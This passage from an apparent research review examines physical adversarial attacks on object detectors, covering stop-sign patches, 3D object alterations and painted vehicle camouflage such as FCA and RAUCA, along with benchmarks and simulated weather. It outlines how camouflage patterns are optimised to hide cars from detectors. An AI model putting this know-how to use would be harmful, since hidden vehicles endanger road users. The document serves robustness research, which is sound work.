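Holding the regions fixed avoids the step that removes duplicates, which provides no useful gradient. The researchers changed only the red part of the sign to keep the white letters readable. They printed the signs and photographed them indoors from 5 to 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. With the more conspicuous of two versions, Faster R-CNN detected a person instead of a stop sign in 87% of the photographs. The researchers also filmed the signs from a moving car and reported that the signs consistently fooled the detector.

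*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the algorithm behind the original signs because the changes it produced were not enough to fool a detector. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side, with success rates of up to 92.4%. Their patterns also worked on three detectors not used in the optimisation, with success rates of up to 72% outdoors.

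Lu and colleagues were right about patterns made for classifiers, but patterns made for detectors can fool detectors. Their explanation applies less well to poses. Moving the bounding box by a few pixels can disrupt a delicate pattern on a stop sign, but it doesn't change the pose of an overturned bus. The failure of the early stop-sign attacks is therefore only weak evidence that poses that fool classifiers won't fool detectors.

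### Altered shapes and surfaces

An attacker can also reshape an object instead of turning it. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used a differentiable renderer to move the corners of an object's surface mesh slightly, or to recolour the surface. It kept the surface smooth by penalising differences in movement between neighbouring corners. Against two classifiers, nearly every attempt produced the chosen wrong label, while people still recognised the objects in about 99% of trials.

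They then attacked YOLOv3 directly. Their loss, like that of *Agent-OBJ*, was the highest score for the target label in any box. They altered one object to hide another. In a computer-generated room, they put a 3D model of a rabbit on a desk and changed the rabbit's shape or surface until YOLOv3 missed the table, or everything in the room. In a real outdoor photograph, they inserted an altered object that made the detector miss a dog, and another that made it miss a bicycle.

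These are single scenes with no success rate. They also show that one method can attack both kinds of model, which is a weaker finding than transfer from a classifier to a detector.

Xiao and colleagues also rendered their altered objects in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer that is slower and, as they used it, provides no gradients. With the same camera and lighting settings, the objects still fooled the two classifiers about 60% of the time. The rate ranged from 32% to 83% depending on the target label, and the classifiers rarely gave the wrong label that the attack had aimed for. The researchers ran only one trial on YOLOv3. They estimated the camera and lighting of a Mitsuba scene, varied those estimates randomly while reshaping the rabbit, and hid one chair from the detector.

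Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested transfer from classifiers to a detector in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*. Their method, TT3D, reconstructs an object from a few photographs and changes its surface and shape until a classifier gives it a chosen wrong label. They then showed the altered objects to Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever the user names in words. It found the wrong object with a score above 0.5 in 76.94% of cases. The attack succeeded against a captioning model in 32.33% of cases.

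Whether an adversarial object fools other models seems to depend heavily on how the search changes its surface. Optimising the colour of each point directly produced objects that fooled the classifier used in the search 99.9% of the time but other classifiers less than 9% of the time. TT3D instead adjusts a neural radiance field, a compact neural model of the object's appearance, so that many points change together. Its objects fooled the other classifiers between 52% and 89% of the time. The direct method apparently exploited details of one classifier, so its objects would probably not have fooled a detector.

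The 76.94% success rate needs some caution because the main results don't include how often Grounding DINO finds the chosen wrong label on the unaltered object. The team showed each object on a plain white background and counted a success whenever the detector found that label. With only one object in view, an open-vocabulary detector may accept a wrong label fairly easily, so some of these successes could have occurred without the attack. The objects also kept their ordinary poses, so the result concerns appearance rather than orientation.

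### Rotation, recolouring and camouflage

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks on detectors. None of them rotates or recolours the whole image, and the survey's experiments don't include such an attack either.

Alcorn and colleagues mention studies from the same period that found classifiers and detectors sensitive to small shifts of an object within the image. This makes it plausible that attacks using shifts would carry over, but the findings don't show whether a shift chosen to fool a classifier also fools a detector.

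The survey also reports no tests of whether natural-looking camouflage made for classifiers fools detectors. Vehicle camouflage methods such as *FCA* and *ACTIVE* optimise the paint against a detector from the start, so their success does not show whether a classifier's failures carry over.

### Pixel noise passed between detectors

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well attacks that make small changes to pixels transfer between detectors. They generated the noise on four detectors (YOLOv3, SSD, Faster R-CNN and FCOS) and tested it on others. They also tested random noise of the same maximum strength to see how much damage any noise would do. The figures below are percentage falls in the detection score at an IoU of 0.5.

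| Detector | Random noise | Noise made on the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (larger version) | 5.3% | 23.3% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| GLIP (largest version) | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO (larger version) | 2.5% | 6.1% |

Newer detectors generally lost less, although DETR lost slightly more than the older Faster R-CNN. The older detectors' similarity to the models that produced the noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference. When the researchers instead generated noise on YOLOv3 and a small version of GLIP, the largest GLIP still lost only 4.8% and Grounding DINO 4.9%.

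Performance fell much more on small objects than on large ones, even for the most resistant detectors. Under the noise from four detectors, Grounding DINO lost 14.2% on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and 3.5% on those larger than 96 × 96.

We can learn little about poses from this, because the noise was transferred from one detector to another, with no classifier involved, and because most pixel attacks have no counterpart in the physical scene, as Zeng and colleagues found with AlexNet. The result for small objects is more useful because it strengthens the suspicion that distance inflated the failure rate in the pose test.

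### Would current detectors fail too?

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and many newer detectors were trained on much larger sets of images and text. Two recent studies looked for weaknesses in open-vocabulary detectors, but neither repeated the pose test.

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint new objects into street scenes and found that open-vocabulary detectors overlooked some of them. Whether the detectors missed an object depended strongly on where it was in the image, more than on what it was. Position is part of an object's pose, so this suggests that newer detectors still have trouble with some placements.

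*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared six families of open-vocabulary detector on images degraded with blur, simulated air turbulence and pixelation. Some were far more fragile than others. Versions of GLIP and YOLO-World had similar scores on clean images, 46.6 and 45.4, but on pixelated images GLIP's score fell to 26.2 and YOLO-World's to 10.1. Small objects again suffered more than large ones.

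The best predictor of these losses was the backbone, the part of a detector that first turns the image into features. Detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of their accuracy, even when the rest of their design and their training data differed. This could be one reason failures carry over from classifiers, because networks such as ResNet and Swin serve both as classifiers and as detector backbones. If the backbone produces poor features for an object in an odd pose, the later stages may not be able to correct the error.

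That explanation doesn't fully account for the pixel-noise results. Nguyen and colleagues made noise using a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. It reduced RetinaNet's score by 19%, but FCOS's and DETR's by only 7% each, although all of them use ResNet-50. Detectors with the same backbone design can evidently respond differently to an attack tuned to one model. They probably respond to odd poses more as they do to blur, since neither has to be tuned to a particular model, but Pathak and colleagues didn't test poses.

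Current detectors probably handle overturned vehicles better than YOLOv3 did. Researchers could measure any improvement by running a classifier and a current detector on the same random poses, comparing objects of equal size in the image, and requiring an accurate box as well as the right label.

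## Do painted patterns still hide objects when weather and viewpoint change?

Researchers have studied paint more than any other part of a scene that an attacker can change, and much of that work is about hiding cars. The painted pattern stays the same while the light and weather change and cameras capture the car from unplanned angles. In simulation, the best patterns keep working in most weather but lose much of their effect when the camera moves. Random noise painted on a car also hides it surprisingly often, so some of the reported success has little to do with optimising the pattern.

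### Making a pattern

*FCA* is a useful example because later methods keep most of its steps. Its developers started with 12,500 images of a car in CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, and recorded the camera position for each. The pattern begins as random noise. For each small batch of images, the method then repeats these steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the car.
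2. A differentiable renderer draws a 3D model of the car with the current pattern, from the same camera position.
3. The software pastes the drawn car over the original one.
4. YOLOv3 processes the combined image, and the loss measures how well it still detects the car.
5. The software traces the loss back through the detector and the renderer, and adjusts the pattern slightly.

The pasting step is simple arithmetic on each pixel:

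I′ = m × O + (1 − m) × I

O is the drawn car, I is the simulator's image, and m is 1 on the car and 0 everywhere else. The loss also penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth.

Pasting the car into the street image is also the weak point, because the simulator renders the street with its sun and shadows, while a simpler program renders the car with a separate light source. On a foggy evening, this produces a crisp, bright car in a dim grey street. A pattern optimised on such images may not work on a car that is itself in the fog.

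### From CAMOU to RAUCA

CAMOU (2019) was an early attempt to camouflage a car in a simulator. It had no differentiable renderer, so it trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together and predict the detection result for a given pattern. It then optimised the pattern against this network and repeated it across the car. Because the network never renders the car, the pattern can exploit errors in the network's predictions.

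*FCA* used a real renderer instead of the stand-in, and replaced the repeating pattern with a single one covering the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights. *FCA* tested this pattern on four detectors other than the one used to optimise it. The table gives the percentage of images in which each detector found the car, first in the simulator and then on a toy car.

| Detector | Simulator: unpainted | CAMOU | *FCA* | Toy car: unpainted | CAMOU | *FCA* |
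|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92 | 74 | 32 | 100 | 72 | 65 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86 | 70 | 34 | 89 | 44 | 24 |
| SSD | 82 | 74 | 29 | 78 | 41 | 29 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89 | 76 | 31 | 97 | 53 | 29 |

Covering the whole car explains only part of the improvement. DAS, an earlier method, painted just the roof, bonnet and doors, and YOLOv5 still found 73% of the cars. Extending DAS to the whole body lowered this to 61%. The further drop to 32% is probably due in large part to the loss function, because DAS was designed to disrupt a model's attention rather than the boxes it predicts.

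The researchers printed the patterns on an office laser printer, stuck them on the toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, from eight directions and three distances. The pattern still worked, but on YOLOv5 its lead over CAMOU shrank from 42 percentage points to 7.

The paper also tests the effect of distance, using rendered cars on a plain background. The pattern hid nearly every car from YOLOv5 at the two closest distances, between 69% and 92% of cars at a distance of 10, and nearly every car at 20. The higher success rate at 20 is suspicious because the rate covers only cars that the detector found before painting. A distant car is small, so few may have qualified, and those few may have been borderline detections. The paper doesn't report how many cars qualified.

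*RAUCA* addressed the mismatch between the drawn car and the street by adding a neural network. The network takes the simulator's image of the car without the pattern and computes two maps of the light and weather on the car's surface. The software multiplies the drawn car by one map, pixel by pixel, and adds the other. Suppose the pattern has light patches with a brightness of 200 next to dark ones at 60. If fog makes the two maps 0.4 and 110 at that spot, the patches come out at 190 and 134, and the contrast between them drops from 140 to 56. The search then has to find a pattern that works with much less contrast.

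The researchers optimised the pattern on 40,960 images, which covered 16 weather settings, 20 locations and 128 camera positions. They measured how much the new renderer and the varied weather each contributed, using YOLOv3's average precision for cars (lower means a stronger attack):

| | One weather setting | 16 weather settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old renderer | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| New renderer | 0.42 | 0.30 |

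With the old renderer, adding weather to the images made the attack slightly less effective, presumably because more of them then showed a crisp car in a foggy street. Varied weather helped only when the renderer could also apply it to the car. Collecting more backgrounds may therefore not be enough to make a pattern robust.

The pattern also worked in 16 weather settings that the search had not used. YOLOv3 kept 45% of its average precision there, compared with 43% in the settings the search had used. But the original settings were less varied than they appear. They combined four fog densities with four sun heights, two of them below the horizon. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* that CARLA stays dark whenever the sun is below the horizon, so half of the settings were night scenes. Their extended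 version of the method replaced one of those sun heights with 10 degrees above the horizon, shifted the camera positions randomly, and gave the car the surface of a vinyl sticker instead of paint.

The older renderer optimised colours triangle by triangle on the car's surface, and a separate step then converted the result into a flat, printable image. The conversion stretched and reshaped the colours, which weakened the attack. The new version avoids this by optimising the printable image directly.

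### What random noise does

The main comparison in *RAUCA* includes a car covered in a random pattern, a control that *FCA* lacked. These are average precision scores in the 16 familiar weather settings:

| Paint | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Deformable DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| *FCA* | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
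| *ACTIVE* | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| *RAUCA* | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

On Faster R-CNN, the *FCA* pattern did no better than the random one, although it had cut detection from 86% to 34% in its developers' own test. The two tests used different measures and scenes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the pattern's advantage over random paint doesn't hold in all conditions. Even for the *RAUCA* pattern, random paint alone produced between a fifth and two fifths of the fall in detection, depending on the detector.

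An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the benign detection rate (the rate for the unpainted object) and the rate for a random pattern under the same conditions. In a hypothetical test on 100 frames of a bus in the rain, a detector finds the unpainted bus in 90 frames, a bus covered in random noise in 50, and a bus with an optimised pattern in 20. A paper that reported only the last figure could claim 80% success. But rain alone accounts for about 10 of the 80 missed frames and any loud pattern for about 40 more, which leaves roughly 30 for the optimisation.

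For a safety test, a failure on random noise may be more worrying than a successful attack, because it can happen without an attacker. A bus with an unusual advertisement might be enough to cause such a failure.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran both controls in *PADetBench*, testing 48 detectors in CARLA with 7,200 images for each pattern. The images covered ten weather conditions, eight directions, five distances and two camera heights, and every pattern appeared in the same scenes. The table shows mAP@50 for five of the detectors.

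| Detector | Unpainted | Random noise | *ACTIVE* | CAMOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| EfficientNet | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DETR almost stops detecting the cars when they are covered in noise, so it is a poor test of whether optimisation works. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 lose far less, and *ACTIVE* lowers their scores hardly more than noise does. Faster R-CNN gives the clearest evidence for optimisation, because its score with *ACTIVE* was less than half its score with noise. But it scored higher with four of the benchmark's eight optimised patterns than with noise. This is partly a failure of transfer, because some of the eight were designed for other tasks, such as fooling models that estimate depth.

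### Harder conditions in the benchmarks

The attacks in *PADetBench* were mostly weaker than their original papers had reported. To find out why, Lian and colleagues reran several attacks on YOLOv7 without rain, snow, fog, night or long distances, and the attacks became notably stronger. The detector stayed the same, so newer detectors can't explain the difference, but the test doesn't separate the effect of weather from that of distance.

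They also ran smaller tests of 100 images that varied one condition at a time. With the *ACTIVE* pattern on the car, YOLOv8 found the car in every image as the camera circled it, but in only 64% as the camera's height changed. It found the unpainted car every time in both tests, and the noise-covered car in 92% of images as the height changed. So at some heights the pattern hid the car far more often than noise did, and a test that only circled the car at one height would have missed this effect.

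Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, built another benchmark in CARLA, the DCI dataset. One part samples more than 20,000 positions with 40 angles and 15 distances. The other follows seven traffic scenes, such as leaving a car park, at clear noon, on a clear night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. They tested three attacks on YOLOv3, YOLOv6 and Faster R-CNN, and the effects were small. In the broad sample, the *FCA* pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 65 to 57 and YOLOv6's by 5 points.

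Within each scene, results were similar in all three kinds of weather, but they varied a lot between scenes. Averaged over the three attacks, YOLOv3's score fell by 26 points in one scene on a straight road but rose by 7 in one viewed from a stationary car. This fits the idea that viewpoint matters more than weather, although the scenes differ in many ways besides camera angle, and none of the weather settings includes fog.

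The small effects are less informative than they look, because the patterns may have been unfinished. Jiang and colleagues optimised them afresh in one pass through their images with a step size of 0.00001, whereas the original *FCA* used five passes and a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times larger. The benchmark also has no random-pattern control. *RAUCA* later more than doubled the fall that *FCA* caused in YOLOv3's score, which counts against Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that attack methods may be nearing a limit.

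### A hundred combinations in ALLUDE

Phute and colleagues released the newest of these benchmarks in July 2026, and it is the most explicit attempt to compare weather with viewpoint. Their system offers 10 objects (each in its own scene), 9 weather and lighting conditions, 5 camera paths, 4 search methods and 3 detectors, which makes 5,400 combinations. They drew 100 of these by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each factor's options appear about equally often. For each sampled combination, they both optimised and scored a new pattern under that combination's weather and camera path.

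The 14 combinations in which the detector missed the unpainted object were excluded. Of the remaining 86 attacks, 40 were counted as successful because they brought mAP@50 below 0.5. In 62 of the 86, mAP@50 fell by at least 0.10.

This accounting is better than in most earlier work, but the researchers excluded a combination only if the unpainted object scored zero. If weather alone had lowered the score to 0.45, a useless pattern would still have counted as a success.

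To find out which factors mattered, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the probability of success from the five factors. They measured its fit by McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(null)

L is the probability a model assigns to the observed outcomes. The null model includes none of the five factors. The researchers then removed one factor at a time, refitted the model and recorded how much worse the fit became.

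| Factor | Fall in fit when removed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Search method | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

All eight attacks on traffic lights succeeded, compared with four of eight on cars, one in ten on pedestrians and none of ten on fire hydrants. Phute and colleagues think that detectors recognise hydrants and people mainly by their outline, which paint can't change. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of outline from other differences. Every hydrant stood in the same small town and every traffic light in the same city grid, so the results may partly reflect the backgrounds. The search could paint only the pedestrian's clothes, and the patterns also appeared differently on different objects' surfaces.

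The attack success rate was 78% for a fixed raised camera, 65% for a tight circle around the object, 45% for a wide circle, 41% for a fixed frontal camera and 20% for a flyover. The paper concludes that more varied views are harder to attack. The flyover result supports this, but the fixed frontal view was harder to attack than the tight circle. Distance and camera height probably matter as well as movement.

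The weather result needs the most careful interpretation. With 86 outcomes and 26 columns of predictors, the model could easily miss a moderate effect. More importantly, the search always optimized patterns for weather that was specified in advance. The result suggests that an attacker can usually make a pattern for heavy rain or for dusk, provided the detector still finds the unpainted object. It doesn't show whether a pattern made for noon still works in rain.

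### One pattern in thirteen conditions

The second experiment in *ALLUDE* tests whether a painted pattern still hides a car when the weather and viewpoint change. It is the harder test because the pattern has to stay the same in all conditions, as it would on a real car. Phute and colleagues took an Audi E-Tron, the car that most of these papers use, and gave it six finishes: ordinary paint, random noise, three published patterns and a new one. They optimised the new pattern against DETR for a fixed raised camera at clear noon, with no limit on the colours, and then left it unchanged. The table gives DETR's mAP@50 for the car. All nine weather conditions use the fixed raised camera, and the four other camera paths use clear noon.

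| Condition | Ordinary | Random | CAMOU | *FCA* | *RAUCA* | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
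| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed frontal camera | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight circle | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide circle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

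Two patterns, *RAUCA* and the new one, hid the car completely in all nine weather conditions, which Phute and colleagues describe as weather-invariant suppression. But random noise also lowered the score to 0.00 at night and in heavy fog, 0.03 in heavy rain, and 0.10 at dusk and in medium rain. In those five conditions almost any bold pattern would have hidden the car from DETR, so the two patterns' zero scores there don't show that optimisation helped.

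The informative conditions are clear noon, light fog, medium fog and, to some extent, light rain, because DETR still found the noise-covered car in them. The *RAUCA* pattern and the new one hid the car in these conditions too, which is evidence that a pattern can still work when the weather changes, though much weaker evidence than nine zeros suggest. CAMOU failed at noon and in light and medium fog, and succeeded at night and in heavy rain, where noise also succeeded.

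The evidence is weaker still because each weather score comes from 48 nearly identical frames of a parked car, filmed by a fixed camera. This may be why so many of the scores are exactly 0 or 1. The control was also a single sample of noise, and another sample might give different results, so a better test would use a dozen.

When the camera moved, every pattern became much weaker. The *RAUCA* pattern averaged 0.46 over the four other camera paths, compared with 0.00 in every kind of weather. The new pattern averaged 0.71 and noise averaged 0.81. On the flyover and the tight circle, noise hid the car better than both the new pattern and *FCA*. Only *RAUCA* beat noise on all four paths.

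*RAUCA* optimised its pattern against a different detector, YOLOv3, and in a different renderer, yet that pattern still outperformed the new one on DETR. The new pattern was optimised against DETR in the same renderer used for the test, but from only one view. Optimising over 128 camera positions apparently helped more than optimising against the right detector.

No row combines a changing viewpoint with bad weather, as happens when a car drives past a junction camera in the rain. The low scores for noise at dusk and in the rain suggest that some patterns might even hide objects better in those conditions than at noon.

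### Printed patterns on model cars

*RAUCA* also includes the most thorough physical trial of these patterns. The researchers printed five of them, stuck them on 1:12 models of the Audi, and photographed each model 432 times in different light and 120 times in fog from a smoke machine. These are YOLOv3's average precision scores:

| Paint | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
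| *FCA* | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| *ACTIVE* | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| *RAUCA* | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The patterns clearly work on a physical object, and they still work in darkness and fog. The smaller differences are less reliable. The smoke was hard to keep at a constant density, and in fog YOLOv3 detected the DAS-painted model better (0.79) than the ordinary one, which suggests an error of several points in the fog results. The trial also had no model with random paint, so it can't show how much of the effect at night or in fog comes from optimisation.

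Nearly all the patterns worked better on the physical models than in the simulator. The researchers think that the viewpoints they photographed happened to be easier to attack. If so, the choice of camera positions can make a pattern look more effective in a physical trial than in simulation.

A flat printed sheet stretches and wrinkles on the curved body of a full-sized car, which distorts the pattern. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduce this distortion before they start searching for a pattern. They unfold the car's 3D model outwards from the centre of each surface and adjust the flat layout to minimise stretching. The resulting pattern can be applied to an existing car as printed sheets.

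The PAV-Camou method divides each image between two renderers. A physically based renderer, which simulates how light reflects from surfaces, draws the street and the unpainted parts of the car. A differentiable renderer draws the painted parts, so the method can still compute the gradients it uses to optimize the pattern. To find the border between the painted and unpainted parts, the software draws the car in two shades of grey without direct light, because reflections could make a painted door look the same shade as the unpainted body.

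This makes the surroundings more realistic, but the paint still comes from the simpler renderer. Liu and colleagues compensate by randomly varying the paint's brightness and contrast during the search, a cruder method than the learned light and weather maps in *RAUCA*. They photographed a model car with and without the printed pattern, and Faster R-CNN detected it only without the pattern.

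## How is bad weather simulated, and can it be made adversarial?

The painted-car experiments used a game engine's built-in fog and rain, so their results depend on how the engine produces that weather. Researchers have good physical models of fog and falling rain, and have used them to measure how much worse detectors perform in those conditions. A few have also optimised the simulated weather to make a model fail. This harms performance far more than ordinary rain does, but it relies on placing individual drops where no real storm would reliably put them.

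### Fog

Fog scatters away part of the light coming from an object and scatters daylight into the camera. The standard formula, the Koschmieder model, combines the two effects for each pixel:

observed colour = scene colour × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the fog, t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and airlight is the colour of the fog. Visibility, V, is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is roughly the least a person can make out, so β = −ln(0.05) / V, or about 3 / V.

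With a visibility of 150 m, β is about 0.02 per metre, so a bus 50 m away keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of its contrast. If its white panels have a brightness of 180, its dark windows 40 and the fog 210, the camera records 199 for the panels and 147 for the windows. The difference between them shrinks from 140 to 52. At 10 m the difference would be 115, and at 150 m only 7.

The formula needs a distance for every pixel. A game engine already has these distances, but for a photograph the software has to estimate them using lidar, a second camera or a neural network. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, used estimated distances to add fog and rain to street photographs. They found that the distances don't have to be perfect, but sudden changes in distance must line up with the edges in the photograph. Otherwise, a strip of distant road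 beside a bus gets the thin fog meant for the bus, which leaves a visible outline.

Simple image filters ignore how far objects are from the camera. The filters in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) overlay semi-transparent white circles for fog, draw random streaks for rain and lighten dark pixels for snow. In a street photograph, the fog filter could leave a pedestrian 100 m away as clear as a bus at 10 m, and the snow filter would whiten tyres and shadows. Ignoring distance matters less in aerial images, because everything on the ground is about equally far from the camera.

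The Koschmieder model usually assumes even fog and a single airlight colour. These assumptions fail at night, when headlights and street lamps form bright halos. Fog density also varies between studies. *WeatherCity* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula with a density of 0.2, which gives a visibility of only 15 m if its distances are in metres. That is half the visibility in the densest fog Halder and colleagues tested. Results "in fog" are therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports the visibility.

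Researchers simulate fog partly because they have few photographs of real fog. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), the Foggy Driving test set contains just 101 real images.

### Rain and snow

Rain is harder to simulate because some drops are large enough in the image to see individually. Halder and colleagues treat distant and nearby drops differently.

Distant drops are smaller than a pixel and together act like thin fog. The fraction of contrast that remains is t = exp(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d), where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d is the distance in kilometres. In heavy rain of 50 mm/h, a bus 50 m away keeps 81% of its contrast. At 200 mm/h, a rate that usually lasts only minutes outside the tropics, it keeps 58%. Distant drops are therefore a fairly mild problem compared with the fog example, where only 37% of the contrast remained.

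Drops near the camera appear as streaks because they move while the shutter is open. A particle simulator calculates the size, position and speed of each drop. A drop falling at 10 m/s moves 2 cm during a 2-millisecond exposure and 5 cm during a 5-millisecond one. The longer streak is also fainter, because the drop covers each pixel for a smaller share of the exposure. If the drop covers a pixel for 5% of the exposure, 95% of the background light still reaches it. The car's movement changes the direction of the streaks, since a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 cm in 2 milliseconds.

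Each drop also acts as a wide-angle lens, gathering light from a field of 165 degrees. Much of that field lies outside the picture, so the software has to estimate what the surroundings look like. Streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds. Even in rain of 50 mm/h, only about 1% of the drops cover a pixel or more.

Snow needs different shapes and movement from rain. In *WeatherCity*, a raindrop is one long, soft blob, while a snowflake is three blobs crossed at 60 degrees. Both fall and drift with the wind, but snowflakes also flutter at random. The system uses 40,000 particles for rain and 16,000 for snow, and the user has to tune them by hand. *WeatherEdit* (2025) saves computation by filling only a limited box that moves with the camera and reusing the particles that leave it.

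### Lens drops, wet roads and darkness

Poor light and drops on the lens may matter more in a rainy photograph than falling rain. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, examined the rainy images in nuScenes, a large driving dataset. The images are dark, with out-of-focus drops on the lens, and show no falling rain. A simulator that draws only rain streaks therefore leaves out most of what distinguishes these images from clear ones.

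A drop on the lens can blur the same part of the view for many frames, whereas a falling drop is gone by the next frame. Wet roads darken and reflect vehicles and lamps, adding shapes that the detector may mistake for objects. Simulating night takes more than darkening a daytime photograph, which would still have daytime shadows and unlit headlights. *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds puddles and ripples to the road, models headlights and street lamps as separate light sources, and computes the halos they form in fog.

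Rain also changes how the car moves. In most edited videos, the road looks wet but the camera still moves as it did on a dry one. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rainfall rate to set the depth of water on the road, which then determines the tyres' grip, the braking distance and how far the camera tips forward. In five weather cases not used for calibration, its stopping distances differed from those of an established vehicle simulator by 0.14 m on average. Modelling this motion is important for testing whether a car detects a pedestrian in time to stop, but it matters little for testing a detector on single images.

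### Choosing a way to add weather

Testers can choose among several kinds of software, which have different strengths:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Full control of scene, camera and weather, with exact boxes | Streets and vehicles may look artificial |
| Physics-based overlay on photographs | Real streets, with rain in mm/h and fog in metres of visibility | Roads usually stay dry and the viewpoint is fixed |
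| Network trained to turn clear images into rainy ones | Convincing wetness and gloom | No control over the amount of rain |
| Text-guided image editor | Almost any weather from a written prompt | May distort or move objects |
| Editor based on 3D Gaussian splatting | Consistent weather across frames and camera positions | Often slow to prepare each scene |

Distortion is a serious problem for a detector test, because the original bounding box no longer fits a bus that the image editor has warped or shifted. Wu and colleagues saw general-purpose editors bend vehicles, invent structures and misplace lane markings. They address this by fitting one 3D scene to photographs edited to show several kinds of weather. The weather can change the colours in this scene but not the positions of objects. They used a segmentation model to measure how well the objects in the original and edited images agreed.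 On scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, agreement rose from 0.84 with the image editor alone to 0.92 with their method. They didn't test whether detectors behaved normally on the resulting images.

Other recent editors focus on realism or speed. *RainyGS* (2025) adds physical simulation of rain to Gaussian-splatting scenes. *AutoWeather4D* estimates distances and surface properties directly instead of fitting a scene to each video, which can take up to an hour. Adding fog to a video takes about three minutes, plus two minutes of labelling that can be reused for its other weather effects. Finally, a generative model makes the video look more like camera footage. The system restricts that model to the outlines of the rendered scene, but a tester would still need to check that small or distant objects remain in the video.

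### How much does simulated rain hurt detection?

Halder and colleagues ran six detectors on 7,480 photographs from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car. They rendered rain onto each photograph at seven rates, up to 200 mm/h, and fog at seven densities, with visibility down to 30 m. The street and the objects stayed the same, so any change in the score was due to the weather.

The reported overall loss in detection was about 15%. In rain of 200 mm/h, every detector scored at least 12% below its clear-weather result, and R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN lost 25–30%. Faster R-CNN and DSOD held up best. Performance fell steadily as the fog thickened but erratically as the rain increased, because the effect of rain depended on which objects the streaks covered. Most detectors could still find large objects facing the camera.

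They asked 35 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real rain scored 0.78, theirs 0.57 and the best earlier method 0.41. For the extended study, Tremblay and colleagues also trained CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn clear images into rainy ones. They then combined the methods by adding physically simulated streaks to the network's wet-looking images. A new group of 67 people rated real rain at 0.77, the network's images at 0.68, the combination at 0.52 and the physical simulation alone at 0.44.

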